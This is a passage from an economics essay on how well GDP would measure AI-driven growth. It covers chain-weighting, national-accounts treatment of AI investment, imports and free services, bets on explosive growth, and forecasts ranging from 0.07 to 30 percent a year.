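Trammell's most extreme model has an endless queue of goods. Each one gets cheaper at an accelerating rate until it is free, and the next good reaches that point soon afterwards. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can read *The Canterbury Tales* online for free, so the supply of copies has already grown enormously, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

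The price of a good is proportional to the time left before it becomes free. People get at most one unit of well-being from each good, with smaller gains from each extra unit, and they buy only the goods nearest the front of the queue. In Trammell's units, GDP grows by 400 percent per unit of time, but the length of that unit is arbitrary. If it is a century, GDP grows 4 percent a year:

| Years until the good is free | Price | Quantity bought | Weight in spending (average good = 1) | Growth in quantity per year | Weight × growth |
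|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 10.5% | 4% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.9% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 4.3% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 21.7% | 4% |

The quantity of a good that is about to become free grows explosively, but people spend almost nothing on it, so it has little weight in GDP, and none once it is free. The exact 4 percent in every row comes from the particular equations, but Trammell argues that the pattern is more general: a maturing good's shrinking share of spending can offset its faster growth. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2024) similarly finds that a constant number of new goods per year can sustain GDP growth without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of goods.

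Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady for so long. Bessen's data on cloth, steel and cars fit the pattern, since each took a rising and then a falling share of spending.

But in this model, GDP would still record an acceleration caused by AI. GDP growth is constant because goods become free at a constant pace. If AI made the queue move ten times as fast, GDP growth would rise from 4 to 40 percent a year. Trammell similarly argues that growth could be explosive because machines working 100 times as fast as people could fit a thousand years of inventions into ten. Growth would stay slow only if some steps had to happen one after another, or if the machines invented many more slow-growing goods than people would have.

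### How much weight to give the argument

Cost disease may explain the same facts without any new goods. Computers, light and farming all lost weight in GDP because people spent more on things that already existed and improved slowly, such as housing and healthcare. Trammell and Jones label their quartet example "Baumol cost disease". The arithmetic doesn't depend on the quartets being new, since growth would slow in the same way if people had always had them but only started to want them once food was plentiful.

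Ordinary cost disease depends on some existing activity that machines can't speed up, and full automation would in principle remove every such bottleneck except fixed resources such as land. Trammell's argument requires only that the machines also make something new that people want badly and whose output grows slowly. Nobody can check in advance whether they will. Trammell accepts that the opposite could also happen, with people shifting their spending towards goods whose output grows unusually fast.

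Real GDP tracks prosperity in most comparisons people make. Life is generally better in richer countries and in later decades. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, combined consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality into one measure of welfare and found it highly correlated with GDP per person across countries, though with some large gaps. For example, living standards in Western Europe were much closer to those in the US than GDP implied.

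Trammell replies that these correlations are little help in choosing between possible futures. Even in the world where each invention lowers growth, countries with higher GDP would be more prosperous at any given time, recessions would still be bad, and GDP and prosperity would both rise over the centuries. The correlations therefore can't refute the argument, but they don't support it either. History followed only one path, so there is no record of how GDP would have grown if people had invented different things.

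Going back to fixed prices would remove path dependence, but the result would depend heavily on the base year, as it did for computers in the 1990s. In the food and music example, everything becomes ten times as plentiful, so GDP at any fixed prices rises tenfold on either route. In the σ = 0.5 case of good A, output after ten years is 4.5 times its starting level at the original prices and 1.1 times at the final ones, while people are 1.23 times better off.

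Wentworth still thinks GDP at 1960 prices is the right guide to how strange today's world would look to someone from 1960. Trammell's counterexample is an invention that turns the oceans into orange juice. Measured at last year's juice prices, GDP would rise enormously, although people would gain little beyond free juice. Chained GDP would be distorted less, because the price of juice would collapse and people would soon spend their money on other things.

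## Industrial activity that GDP records poorly

Chain-weighting can give a fast-growing good very little weight, but only if GDP includes that good. Some production never enters GDP, some enters another country's GDP, and some is adjusted with a price index that misses most of the improvement in quality. Whether GDP could miss a large expansion of machines, factories and computing for these reasons depends on what the machines are for and who pays for them.

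GDP would record most of an industrial explosion. A firm that buys a $30,000 robot and keeps it adds $30,000 to investment, and so to the GDP of the country that made the robot. *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* (Klein 2025) explains that BEA counts as investment anything that businesses use repeatedly in production for more than a year. If robots, factories and power stations made up 20 percent of all spending and production of them grew 50 percent a year, they would add ten percentage points to real GDP growth. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery and construction alone make up more than a third of output.

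The one-year rule could matter if growth were extremely fast. Suppose firms spend $10 million a year on robots that last 14 months, then switch to flimsier ones that last ten. GDP includes the sturdier robots as investment, but it treats the flimsier ones as something used up in making other goods, like lubricating oil. Firms in an economy that doubled every few months might well choose the flimsier kind.

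### Inputs that firms use up

GDP leaves out intermediate inputs, the things businesses use up in production, such as the flour in a baker's bread. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives the example of a software company that pays $25 to use an AI code generator and sells the finished program for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which the AI company contributes $25 and the software company $75.

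Now suppose that a year later the AI company supplies ten times as much code for the same $25, and the software company still sells one program for $100. GDP has not changed. If the software company used the extra code to sell three programs instead of one, GDP would rise by the value of the other two. GDP therefore records an increase in intermediate production only when it leads to more or better final goods. This is right for measuring what people end up with, but it makes GDP a poor measure of industrial activity.

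Whether an AI service counts as final depends on the buyer. A ChatGPT subscription is consumption if a household pays for it and an intermediate input if a carmaker does. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga's *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists other cases that count directly in GDP. A laboratory that trains a model on rented computers is investing in research, and a foreign firm that uses a data centre in the United States is buying an American export. The three know of no data on how the total divides between final and intermediate use. They assume that most of it is final because few ordinary firms had adopted AI, but this assumption weakens as business use grows.

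### Hardware from abroad

If a US company buys a $100 server from Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $100. GDP subtracts imports, so US GDP doesn't change. The $100 appears in the GDP of Mexico and of the countries that made the parts, so world GDP still includes it.

Technology imports account for much of the gap between the size of the data centre boom and its effect on US growth. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy calculate that investment in information technology added more than a percentage point to annualised US growth in the first quarter of 2025. Net of technology imports, it added almost 0.3 points, then 0.6 and 0.2 points in the next two quarters. Consumer spending added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points over the same three quarters. The investment figures cover all information technology because the accounts do not separate AI. In 2026 the pattern was similar. BEA's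 revised figures for the third quarter raised both AI investment and AI-related imports, and Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that their contributions were about equal in size and opposite in sign.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, to simulate the economy without the AI boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. About half of that, or 1.3 percent of GDP, was above the earlier trend. Furman assumed that three quarters of the extra spending went on imports. He estimated that the boom's cumulative effect was to raise GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the extra spending that came from higher share prices.

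A quarter of the 1.3 percent is domestic. That is about 0.3 percent, the same as the model's GDP gain, so the knock-on effects in the model must roughly cancel. People who earn money from the boom spend some of it, but the Federal Reserve responds by raising interest rates. The 0.3 percent gain in the level of GDP is spread over a little more than two years, so it adds less than 0.15 percentage points a year to growth. If the extra spending kept growing by half a percent of GDP every year, the gain would reach only 0.7 percent by the end of 2028.

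Furman stresses that this is one model. It also leaves out any productivity gains from using AI or from the new data centres, so it measures only the effect of building the machines. So far there is little sign that this omission is large. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by Federal Reserve staff economists, finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small and that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects earlier causes.

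The official figures may miss some of the investment. Klein estimated in August 2025 that US GDP would be about 0.4 percent higher if it fully included the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Carpinelli and colleagues suggest that one cause could be statisticians mistaking servers for intermediate inputs. If customs officials record a $100 imported server but the investment figures miss it, GDP as measured by spending is $100 too low, because the server is subtracted as an import without being added as investment. Such an error could be large compared with Furman's 0.3 percent but is tiny compared with double-digit growth.

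### Work inside firms and homes

Firms also make things for their own use, which leaves no sale to record. For software and research, BEA records investment anyway. In another example from Highfill and colleagues, a telephone company spends $50 on research and $50 on programming to develop its own AI customer-service program. BEA records $100 of investment, as it would if the company had bought the program for $100.

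Estevão (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, argues that official statistics miss much of AI because companies often treat the cost of training models as a running expense. But BEA counts research as investment even when company accounts do not, so the more serious problem is valuing it. BEA bases its research figures mainly on surveys of what firms spend. If a firm replaces 100 researchers, who cost $20 million a year, with an AI system that does the same research for $2 million, recorded investment falls by $18 million. Real investment also appears to fall unless the price index for research drops by 90 percent. If AI made research far cheaper, the accounts could therefore miss much of it, at least until the discoveries led to better products.

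Until recently the rules also excluded data that firms collect and organise for their own use. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for GDP, treats such data as an asset. According to BEA's experimental estimates in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, the change would have raised US growth by 0.07 percentage points a year between 2002 and 2024.

Household work is a bigger omission. Cooking a meal adds to GDP in a restaurant but not at home, as Trammell notes. Suppose a family that pays a cleaner $12,000 a year buys a $20,000 robot instead. GDP includes the robot in the year of purchase but never includes its cleaning, although the house is just as clean. If the family hired the same robot from a cleaning company, GDP would include every visit. Buying the robot need not lower GDP, since the family can spend the $12,000 on something else and the cleaner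 can find another job. But if household robots became common, GDP would omit a large and growing amount of useful work.

### Free services

Many people use AI chatbots without paying. If an AI company rents $30 of computing to answer a free user's questions, the computing firm's contribution to GDP rises by $30 and the AI company's falls by $30. GDP doesn't count the user's benefit. If advertisers pay for the service, their payment is an intermediate input to whatever they sell.

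One remedy is to ask people what a service is worth to them. In *GDP-B* (the B stands for benefits), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) ran experiments in which people chose between keeping a product and giving it up for money, with incentives to answer honestly. They estimate that Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to growth in well-being and that better smartphones added about 0.63 points.

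The smartphone figure is large next to ordinary growth of 2 percent, and a free AI assistant might be worth more. If 200 million Americans would each need to be paid $1,500 a year to give one up, the total would be $300 billion, or about 1 percent of GDP. Such benefits are hard to add up across products because people would accept very little to give up one chatbot if they could switch to another, but would want a great deal to give up all of them.

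### Computing that improves faster than its price index

Suppose households' spending on AI services rises from $100 to $240. Real consumption of AI is then 3.2 times as high as before if the price index falls 25 percent, and 40 times as high if it falls 94 percent. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate a one-year fall of 94 percent in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper that tries to measure all AI production in the United States, regardless of industry.

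One estimate of spending on AI computing uses the electricity consumption of AI data centres and the kinds of chips inside them to work out how many hours the chips ran. Multiplying those hours by the rental price of each kind of chip gives spending of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Physical computing output grew faster, roughly tripling each year, because newer chips do more per dollar.

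They then adjust for better software. Nobody publishes how much computing goes to running models for users rather than to training and research, so they assume half. For running models, they track the lowest price on an online marketplace for a model of a given ability. The price per token (roughly a word fragment) fell 97 percent a year. Answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price fell 94 percent a year, and a dollar bought about 16 times as much as it had a year earlier. For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two thirds a year.

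With these adjustments, the output of models in use rose about 39-fold each year and total AI production about 24-fold. These estimates depend on test scores. A model that matches last year's best on exam questions at a sixteenth of the price is not necessarily 16 times as useful, and people also use powerful models for trivial jobs. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test performance and economic value is uncertain.

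They also propose a separate account called AI GDP. It treats AI as an island that imports electricity and human labour, exports AI services and keeps the new models it trains as investment:

| AI GDP in 2025 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Training and research computing | 110 |
| AI services | 164 |
| Electricity, data centre staff and engineers | −23 |
| Total | 251 |

The total is similar to the revenue of US airlines, or a little under 1 percent of the US economy. After quality adjustment, output grew about 27-fold in 2024 and again in 2025. At 2023 prices, the island produced $31 trillion in 2025, about as much as the rest of the country. No one would have paid 2023 prices for that quantity, so the figure reflects how fast AI prices fell more than how much richer AI made people.

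Most of this output is an intermediate input, which enters GDP only through other products. As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the measured improvement had passed straight into final goods. Even with the extra 4 points, growth in 2025 would have been about 6 percent. The bound also seems sensitive to how one handles a 27-fold change within a year. Multiplying the sector's average share of a $30 trillion economy over 2025, about 0.6 percent, by its continuous growth rate of 332 percent gives about 2 points rather than 4.

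Their concern is future GDP figures, and they do not claim that today's are badly wrong. Better chips and free websites made human workers more productive, so human time and attention limited both the gains and any measurement error. AI might instead replace workers, in which case its price would depend more on what people charge for the same work and might stop falling so fast. Official GDP growth could then rise abruptly, after years in which it did not reflect AI's underlying growth. This is a good reason to measure AI separately now, but a weak reason to expect AI's growth to stay out of GDP, because in their scenario GDP eventually reflects it.

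Statistical agencies have begun to measure AI's place in the economy. The US accounts have no line for AI (Highfill and Samuels, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*), but in June 2026 BEA's director promised experimental figures on the size of the AI economy during 2026 (Arora 2026). Britain's Office for National Statistics is compiling a similar account, described in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*.

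### Machines that wear out quickly

When capital depreciates quickly, GDP overstates how much people can consume without running the capital down. GDP counts machines that replace worn-out ones, while net domestic product subtracts that wear. In the earlier economy with $300 of capital and $100 of output, replacing worn-out capital takes $15 a year, so net product is $85. If all the capital were AI chips that lost 30 percent of their value each year, replacing the lost value would take $90 a year. GDP would still be $100, but people could consume only $10 a year without running the capital down.

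GDP growth rates can mislead in the same way. If GDP rose from $100 to $110 while annual depreciation rose from $15 to $24, that would be 10 percent growth in GDP but only about 1 percent growth in output net of depreciation.

How much this matters depends on how much data centres earn. Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of installing one rack of Nvidia's AI servers at $4.5 million, including its share of the building and cooling. In October 2025 cloud companies charged at least $6.6 million a year to rent one, and running it cost about $0.2 million a year, so the rent could cover the installation cost in about a year. They therefore expect sales of AI services to add about as much to GDP as the investment did.

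Spread over three years, the rack's cost is $1.5 million a year, about a quarter of the $6.4 million it earns after running costs. But if competition cut the annual rent to $2 million, the rack would add $1.8 million to gross output and only $0.3 million to net output. Carpinelli and colleagues likewise expect the boom to raise net income much less than gross income over a long period, because firms must keep replacing the hardware.

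According to ISWGNA (2024), the working group that oversees the international accounting rules, growth in net domestic product is conceptually a better measure of economic growth than GDP growth, and should be used alongside it. But net product depends on estimates of how long assets last, and nobody has yet observed a generation of AI chips over its full service life at this scale.

### Other ways to measure the expansion

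Several alternatives avoid some of these problems at the price of others:

| Measure | What it captures well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | Physical scale, including intermediate production and unpaid work by machines | Gains in efficiency, and whether anyone benefits |
| Physical output, such as tonnes of steel or numbers of robots | How fast industry is reproducing itself | Services, and any common unit for adding steel to robots |
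| Quality-adjusted computing | Growth in the capacity to run AI | Whether the computing does anything useful |
| Net domestic product | Output left after replacing worn-out capital | Free services and household work |
| GDP-B | The value of new and free goods | Industrial production for its own sake |
| Interest rates combined with the value of a statistical life | Well-being, including health and new goods | Which industries are growing, and short-run changes |

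For AI, two of these measures diverged widely in 2025. By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, the cost of powering AI data centres doubled that year, while physical computing tripled and the quality-adjusted output of models in use rose 39-fold. Tracking electricity would have shown fast growth but missed nearly all the improvement in software.

The last measure in the table, the value of a statistical life, is the amount people demand for accepting a small risk of death, scaled up to one life. Suppose 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,370 a year to do a job that will kill, on average, one more of them each year. Together they would receive $13.7 million for one additional expected death, which is the US Department of Transportation's current figure.

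People will demand more as their lives get better, but also as they get richer and an extra dollar matters less to them. Interest rates help to separate the two causes. If savers can earn 5 percent and would give up only 1 percent a year to have money sooner, they must expect each dollar to be worth about 4 percent less to them every year. Otherwise they would save more. Trammell and Jones therefore propose that

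growth in lifetime well-being = growth in the value of a statistical life + impatience − interest rate

All three can be expressed in ordinary dollars, so the formula needs no price index and no count of new goods. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, it gives 6.0 + 1.0 − 4.7, or 2.3 percent a year, a sevenfold rise over the period. Another way of estimating the value of a statistical life gives a fivefold rise, and the conventional consumption-based method gives only a doubling.

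The results are sensitive to the interest rate used. Trammell and Jones report that well-being would have more than halved since 1940 if the true rate were 4 points above the rate on US Treasury bills. Even their preferred figures imply that it fell by 0.5 percent a year between 1980 and 2024, which is hard to believe of a period with large gains in medicine and technology. The approach is promising as a check on GDP over several decades, but nobody could use it to tell whether an AI boom was under way.

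Trammell doubts that any single number will serve every purpose. Energy use is the natural choice for tracking how fast civilisation is using up its available resources, and the value-of-life method for tracking how well off people are. Real GDP growth may be a fair guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people pay attention to things roughly in proportion to what they spend on them.

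### What the wagers pay out on

People who bet on explosive growth have to choose in advance how to measure it. *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of two such bets made by Matthew Barnett, who thinks AI could greatly speed up growth. In the first, Ted Sanders pays Barnett if, before 2043, either real world output or the world's use of primary energy exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in a single year. In the second, the economist Bryan Caplan pays only if world output does. Sanders and Caplan each stake four times as much as Barnett, so Barnett needs a 20 percent chance of winning to break even in either bet. The energy clause gives Barnett a second way to win the first bet, so the bet with Caplan is harder for him to win.

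Caplan has a third bet, with Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy. In Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the condition is that world output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, by the end of 2044. The bet concerns output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", with Caplan as judge. Caplan has agreed to count production that official figures might exclude, such as autonomous AI systems building things in space that no human buys. The same future can settle the three bets differently:

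| Future | Barnett and Sanders | Barnett and Caplan | Karnofsky and Caplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output grows 31% in one year and 3% in all others; energy use grows slowly | Barnett wins | Barnett wins | Caplan wins |
| Robots and data centres raise energy use 35% in one year; output grows 12% that year and 3% in all others | Barnett wins | Caplan wins | Caplan wins |
| World output grows 8% every year; energy use grows 5% | Sanders wins | Caplan wins | Karnofsky wins |

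In the second row, an industrial boom shows up in the energy figures but hardly in output, perhaps because the machines make mostly intermediate goods or because the price of what they make has collapsed. Sanders and Caplan both doubt that AI will bring explosive growth, but only Sanders would lose money in this case. In the third row, two decades of growth at nearly three times the usual rate would make the world more than four times as rich without triggering either of Barnett's bets.

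A newer bet, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), uses official US statistics. The philosopher William MacAskill is among those betting that BEA's figure for real GDP per person will rise at least 15 percent above its earlier peak within a year, by the end of 2033. Benjamin Moll is among those betting that it won't. The terms count only humans as people, even if official statistics ever add AI systems to the population. But they don't correct for what GDP misses, so an American boom that relied on imported chips, household robots and free AI services could change daily life a great deal and MacAskill's side could still lose.

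## Forecasts for the next fifteen years and the assumptions behind them

Even the sceptics Moll and Imas accept that growth could reach double digits in theory. They write that a textbook growth model will produce explosive growth from numbers that look harmless, but they doubt that double-digit growth will happen in the next 10 to 15 years. Published figures for that period range from almost no effect from AI to growth of 30 percent a year.

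### The range of forecasts

Most of the high figures come from people who work or have worked at AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might bring growth in developed countries to 10 or 15 percent, according to *The Companies Disrupting Your Job Are Now Proposing Rules to Protect It*. He began with "I can see a world where", which is weaker than a prediction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the coming decade could see growth of 30 percent a year or more. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has told people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but the phrase gives no time period for each doubling, and two doublings in a decade would need only 15 percent a year.

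In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, compared with just over $30 trillion now. He admitted that the number "sounds very outlandish", according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026). It comes from the most extreme of three scenarios published by the company, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the total as $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices. With 2 percent inflation, that would be about $49 trillion in 2030 dollars. Without AI, the same model puts the economy at about $33.5 trillion.

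*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the model but attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. Clark's own 2025 forecast was far lower, at 3 to 5 percent a year, according to *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (Conversations with Tyler).

Academic estimates vary just as widely. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) collects more than a dozen. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add at most 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect it to add 0.7 to 1.3 points to productivity growth. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get 18 percent growth in a model where machines can do all work within 20 years. Epoch AI's GATE model produces 30 percent growth, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect the United States to average that over the next ten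 years.

RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares a scenario with autonomous AI agents to one where AI remains a set of tools. Annual growth is on average 3.8 percentage points higher with agents, but the median gap is 2.6 points. By 2045, the economy with agents is 3.6 times as large as the one without them. A steady gap of 3.8 points over 20 years would make it only about twice as large, so a minority of very fast simulations probably pulls the average up.

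*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting and members of the public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5 percent a year, against a typical official baseline of 2.0 percent.

| Who and when | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | AI adds at most 0.07 points a year to TFP growth | Ten years |
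| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | AI adds 0.7 to 1.3 points a year to productivity growth | Ten years |
| Karger and colleagues, March 2026 | 2.5% a year (survey median, US) | To 2030 |
| Clark, 2025 | 3–5% a year | Not stated |
| Moll and Imas, September 2026 | 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline | 10–15 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, September 2026 | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% (three US scenarios) | The year to January 2030 |
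| Clark, October 2026 | US GDP of $44 trillion at 2025 prices (the third scenario) | 2030 |
| RAND | Agents add 3.8 points a year compared with tools | 2025–2045 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | 10–15% a year in developed countries, as a possibility | Not stated |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18% a year if machines can do all work | Within 20 years |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 30% a year or more, as a possibility | The decade from 2024 |

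Few of these figures are what somebody expects to happen. Most of the double-digit entries assume that AI improves very fast, and the sources seldom give a probability for that. Erdil and Besiroglu, cited by Karger and colleagues, do estimate roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives, but that horizon is much longer than fifteen years. In the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, growth reaches 10 to 13 percent by 2040, just inside the fifteen-year window.

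The survey also asked about a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory as cheaply and reliably as a human. Economists still expected growth of only about 3.5 percent by 2050. That is very hard to reconcile with the models of full automation, unless the economists think firms will take decades to use the machines or the few remaining tasks will hold back growth. Karger and colleagues did remind respondents that regulation and social norms could delay adoption. The researchers find that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Moll and Imas, for example, describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI's capabilities.

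### Why the estimates differ so much

Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on TFP by multiplying the share of tasks it takes on, the proportion of labour costs it saves on those tasks, and labour's share of costs. He assumed that AI could affect 20 percent of US tasks and that using it would be profitable within ten years in 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With a 27 percent saving in labour costs and a labour share a little under 60 percent, TFP rises by 0.7 percent over the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel put other published estimates into the same formula and got about ten times as much. They also used earlier technologies to estimate that AI would add 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it resembles the computer boom around 2000, and 1.3 if it resembles electrification in 1920s Europe.

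The Anthropic model is much more elaborate, but its results follow nearly the same formula:

| Scenario for 2030 | Share of human tasks done with AI | Productivity gain on those tasks | TFP above path without AI | GDP above path without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 35% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 12% | 57% | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| Extreme | 30% | 123% | 13.4% | 32.4% |

In the extreme scenario, the natural logarithm of the 2.2-fold gain on each task is 0.80, and 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80 gives 14 percent, close to the model's 13.4 percent. The modest scenario has the same TFP gain as Acemoglu's estimate, but over a few years instead of ten. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also build more machines.

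Acemoglu's estimate differs from Clark's $44 trillion mostly because the two use different values for how many tasks people do with AI and how much it helps. Acemoglu's inputs describe what AI could do in 2023, so they are a poor guide to what it will be able to do in 2030. They are more useful as a warning about adoption, because firms would not necessarily profit from using AI for every task it can do.

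Moll and Imas give five assumptions that, in their view, must all hold for double-digit growth. Each has a serious reply.

### Fast, economy-wide automation

Moll and Imas expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags". EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports a similar view from the Forecasting Research Institute, where economists noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took several decades to affect measured productivity. Jobs can also survive the automation of most of their tasks. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, the economist Luis Garicano grants that AI may soon do most of a junior analyst's tasks but denies that the job must therefore disappear.

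The best reply to skeptics of double-digit growth is that automation need not cover the whole economy. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth exceeds 15 percent when AI takes part in 30 percent of human tasks. All of those tasks are cognitive, and the model includes no advanced robots. Potlogea and Ho report a similar threshold for the GATE model.

The assumption that AI use will spread quickly is harder to drop. Korinek and colleagues estimate from data on Claude use in late 2025 that 14 percent of human work is within AI's reach, and they assume that people use AI for a tenth of that, or about 1.4 percent of tasks today. To reach 30 percent by the start of 2030, that share would have to rise 21-fold in three and a half years. The substantial scenario needs roughly a ninefold rise, and the modest one a threefold rise.

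The extreme scenario would not last by itself either. Cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of US workers. If AI helped with all of their work and the gain per task stayed at 2.2-fold, TFP would rise by about 35 percent under the formula, or 3 points a year over ten years. For growth to stay in double digits after that, AI would have to keep getting better at the same tasks, or robots would have to take over the physical ones. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because their model does not include rapid progress in robotics.

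### Continued spending on what machines make

The second assumption is that people keep spending heavily on what machines produce. Moll and Imas argue that they may not, because some money will go to messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and goods that buyers value for the human contact. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this last group the relational sector and expects its share of spending to grow as other things get cheaper, much as American workers once moved off farms.

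According to a reply published on Imas's own site, the rich have spent more than the poor on handmade things since the Dark Ages. But people are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, and they spend almost nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors kept coming up with other things to buy. This is a good argument about performers but a less convincing one about childcare, teaching or nursing, where people already spend a lot and may continue to want a person to do the work.

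How large the relational sector would have to be depends on how fast everything else grows. Suppose relational goods grow 2 percent a year:

| Growth of automated goods | Relational share at which GDP growth falls below 10% |
|---|---|
| 12% | 20% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 40% | 79% |

If automation sped up production only moderately, a modest shift in spending towards human services would end double-digit growth. If output of automated goods grew 40 percent a year, nearly four fifths of all spending would have to go to human services before double-digit growth ended. American farm employment took most of a century to fall from 40 percent of the workforce to a few percent, and a shift at that pace would leave time for a decade of fast growth. But prices would fall much faster this time, which could speed up the shift.

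### Buyers and investors

Someone must buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it. Demand could collapse only under strict conditions, which Imas sets out elsewhere. In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, but the economy is a third larger, so their total income is about the same as it would have been without AI. Capital income is 81 percent higher. Workers as a group could therefore still buy what they would have bought anyway, though knowledge workers would earn 31 percent less in total and workers in other occupations would earn more. The model leaves out the effects of weak demand, so it can't be used to predict whether spending would hold up during a wave of layoffs.

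Investment seems to me the harder condition to meet. *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which annual growth is either 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds to automation.

The extreme scenario requires a capital stock 56 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. If US capital is about $70 trillion, the figure that Erdil and Besiroglu use, that means at least $39 trillion of additional capital. Building it in three and a half years would take about $11 trillion a year on top of normal investment, more than a third of current US output. Furman puts data centre spending in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of about $840 billion, less than a tenth of that. Cheaper chips would reduce the investment needed.

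Korinek and colleagues let capital expand more than five years of saving at historical rates would allow because, they say, much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which firms can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. That may be right for the first few trillion dollars, but I doubt it for $39 trillion. With less capital, the same automation would produce much slower growth.

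### No destructive cyber incidents

Models that predict explosive growth implicitly assume that AI-driven cyber incidents will not destroy economic value. Moll and Imas think this assumption may be wrong.

Attacks would keep growth down only if the damage kept getting worse. If they cost the economy 5 percent of output every year, output would stay 5 percent lower, but growth would slow only in the first year. For attacks to cut growth from 12 to 10 percent for a decade, the share of output lost would have to rise every year and reach about 16 percent. Defenders can use AI too, and firms would spend heavily to avoid losses on that scale.

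Attacks that destroyed equipment would do more harm than attacks that interrupted work. In the AK model, the growth rate is investment minus wear, both as shares of the capital stock, so losing an extra 5 percent of capital each year would cut growth by five percentage points. GDP would show only part of this loss at first, because it doesn't subtract destroyed machines and it counts spending on replacements.

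The caution that follows an attack may matter more than the damage. After one serious attack on a payment system or a power grid, companies and regulators might refuse for years to let AI agents work on anything important. That would slow adoption, so this assumption partly overlaps with the first.

### Automated research

The fifth assumption is that AI automates research and so makes technology advance explosively. Korinek and colleagues give Moll and Imas some support here. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, and that stock's growth rate rises from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year. Research in the model still depends on physical tasks that AI can't do, and a few years is too short for extra research to accumulate. They call the result a likely lower bound because they leave out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.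 More than one economist who reviewed the work argued that it may underestimate how much AI could accelerate technology.

But the same result undermines the claim that all five assumptions must hold, because growth in the extreme scenario reaches 15 percent with almost no help from faster research outside AI. According to Anthropic, the scenario probably does need AI that improves its own successors, since otherwise AI would not become so good at knowledge work by 2030. A short burst of growth requires automated AI research, but not automated research in general.

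Sustaining double-digit growth for a decade or more would require something to replace the one-off gains from automating office work. The candidates are robots that can build more robots and a lasting acceleration of technological progress. Either is possible within 15 years, but it would have to start early in that period to produce a full decade of double-digit growth before 2041.

Moll and Imas suggest that people in the AI industry may generalize from what they see around them to the whole economy, or may believe what suits them. The first explanation is plausible, since AI has gone furthest in software. The second is harder to apply, because Imas works at Google DeepMind and Korinek, whose scenarios mostly keep growth in single digits, works at Anthropic.

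### The wager of August 2026

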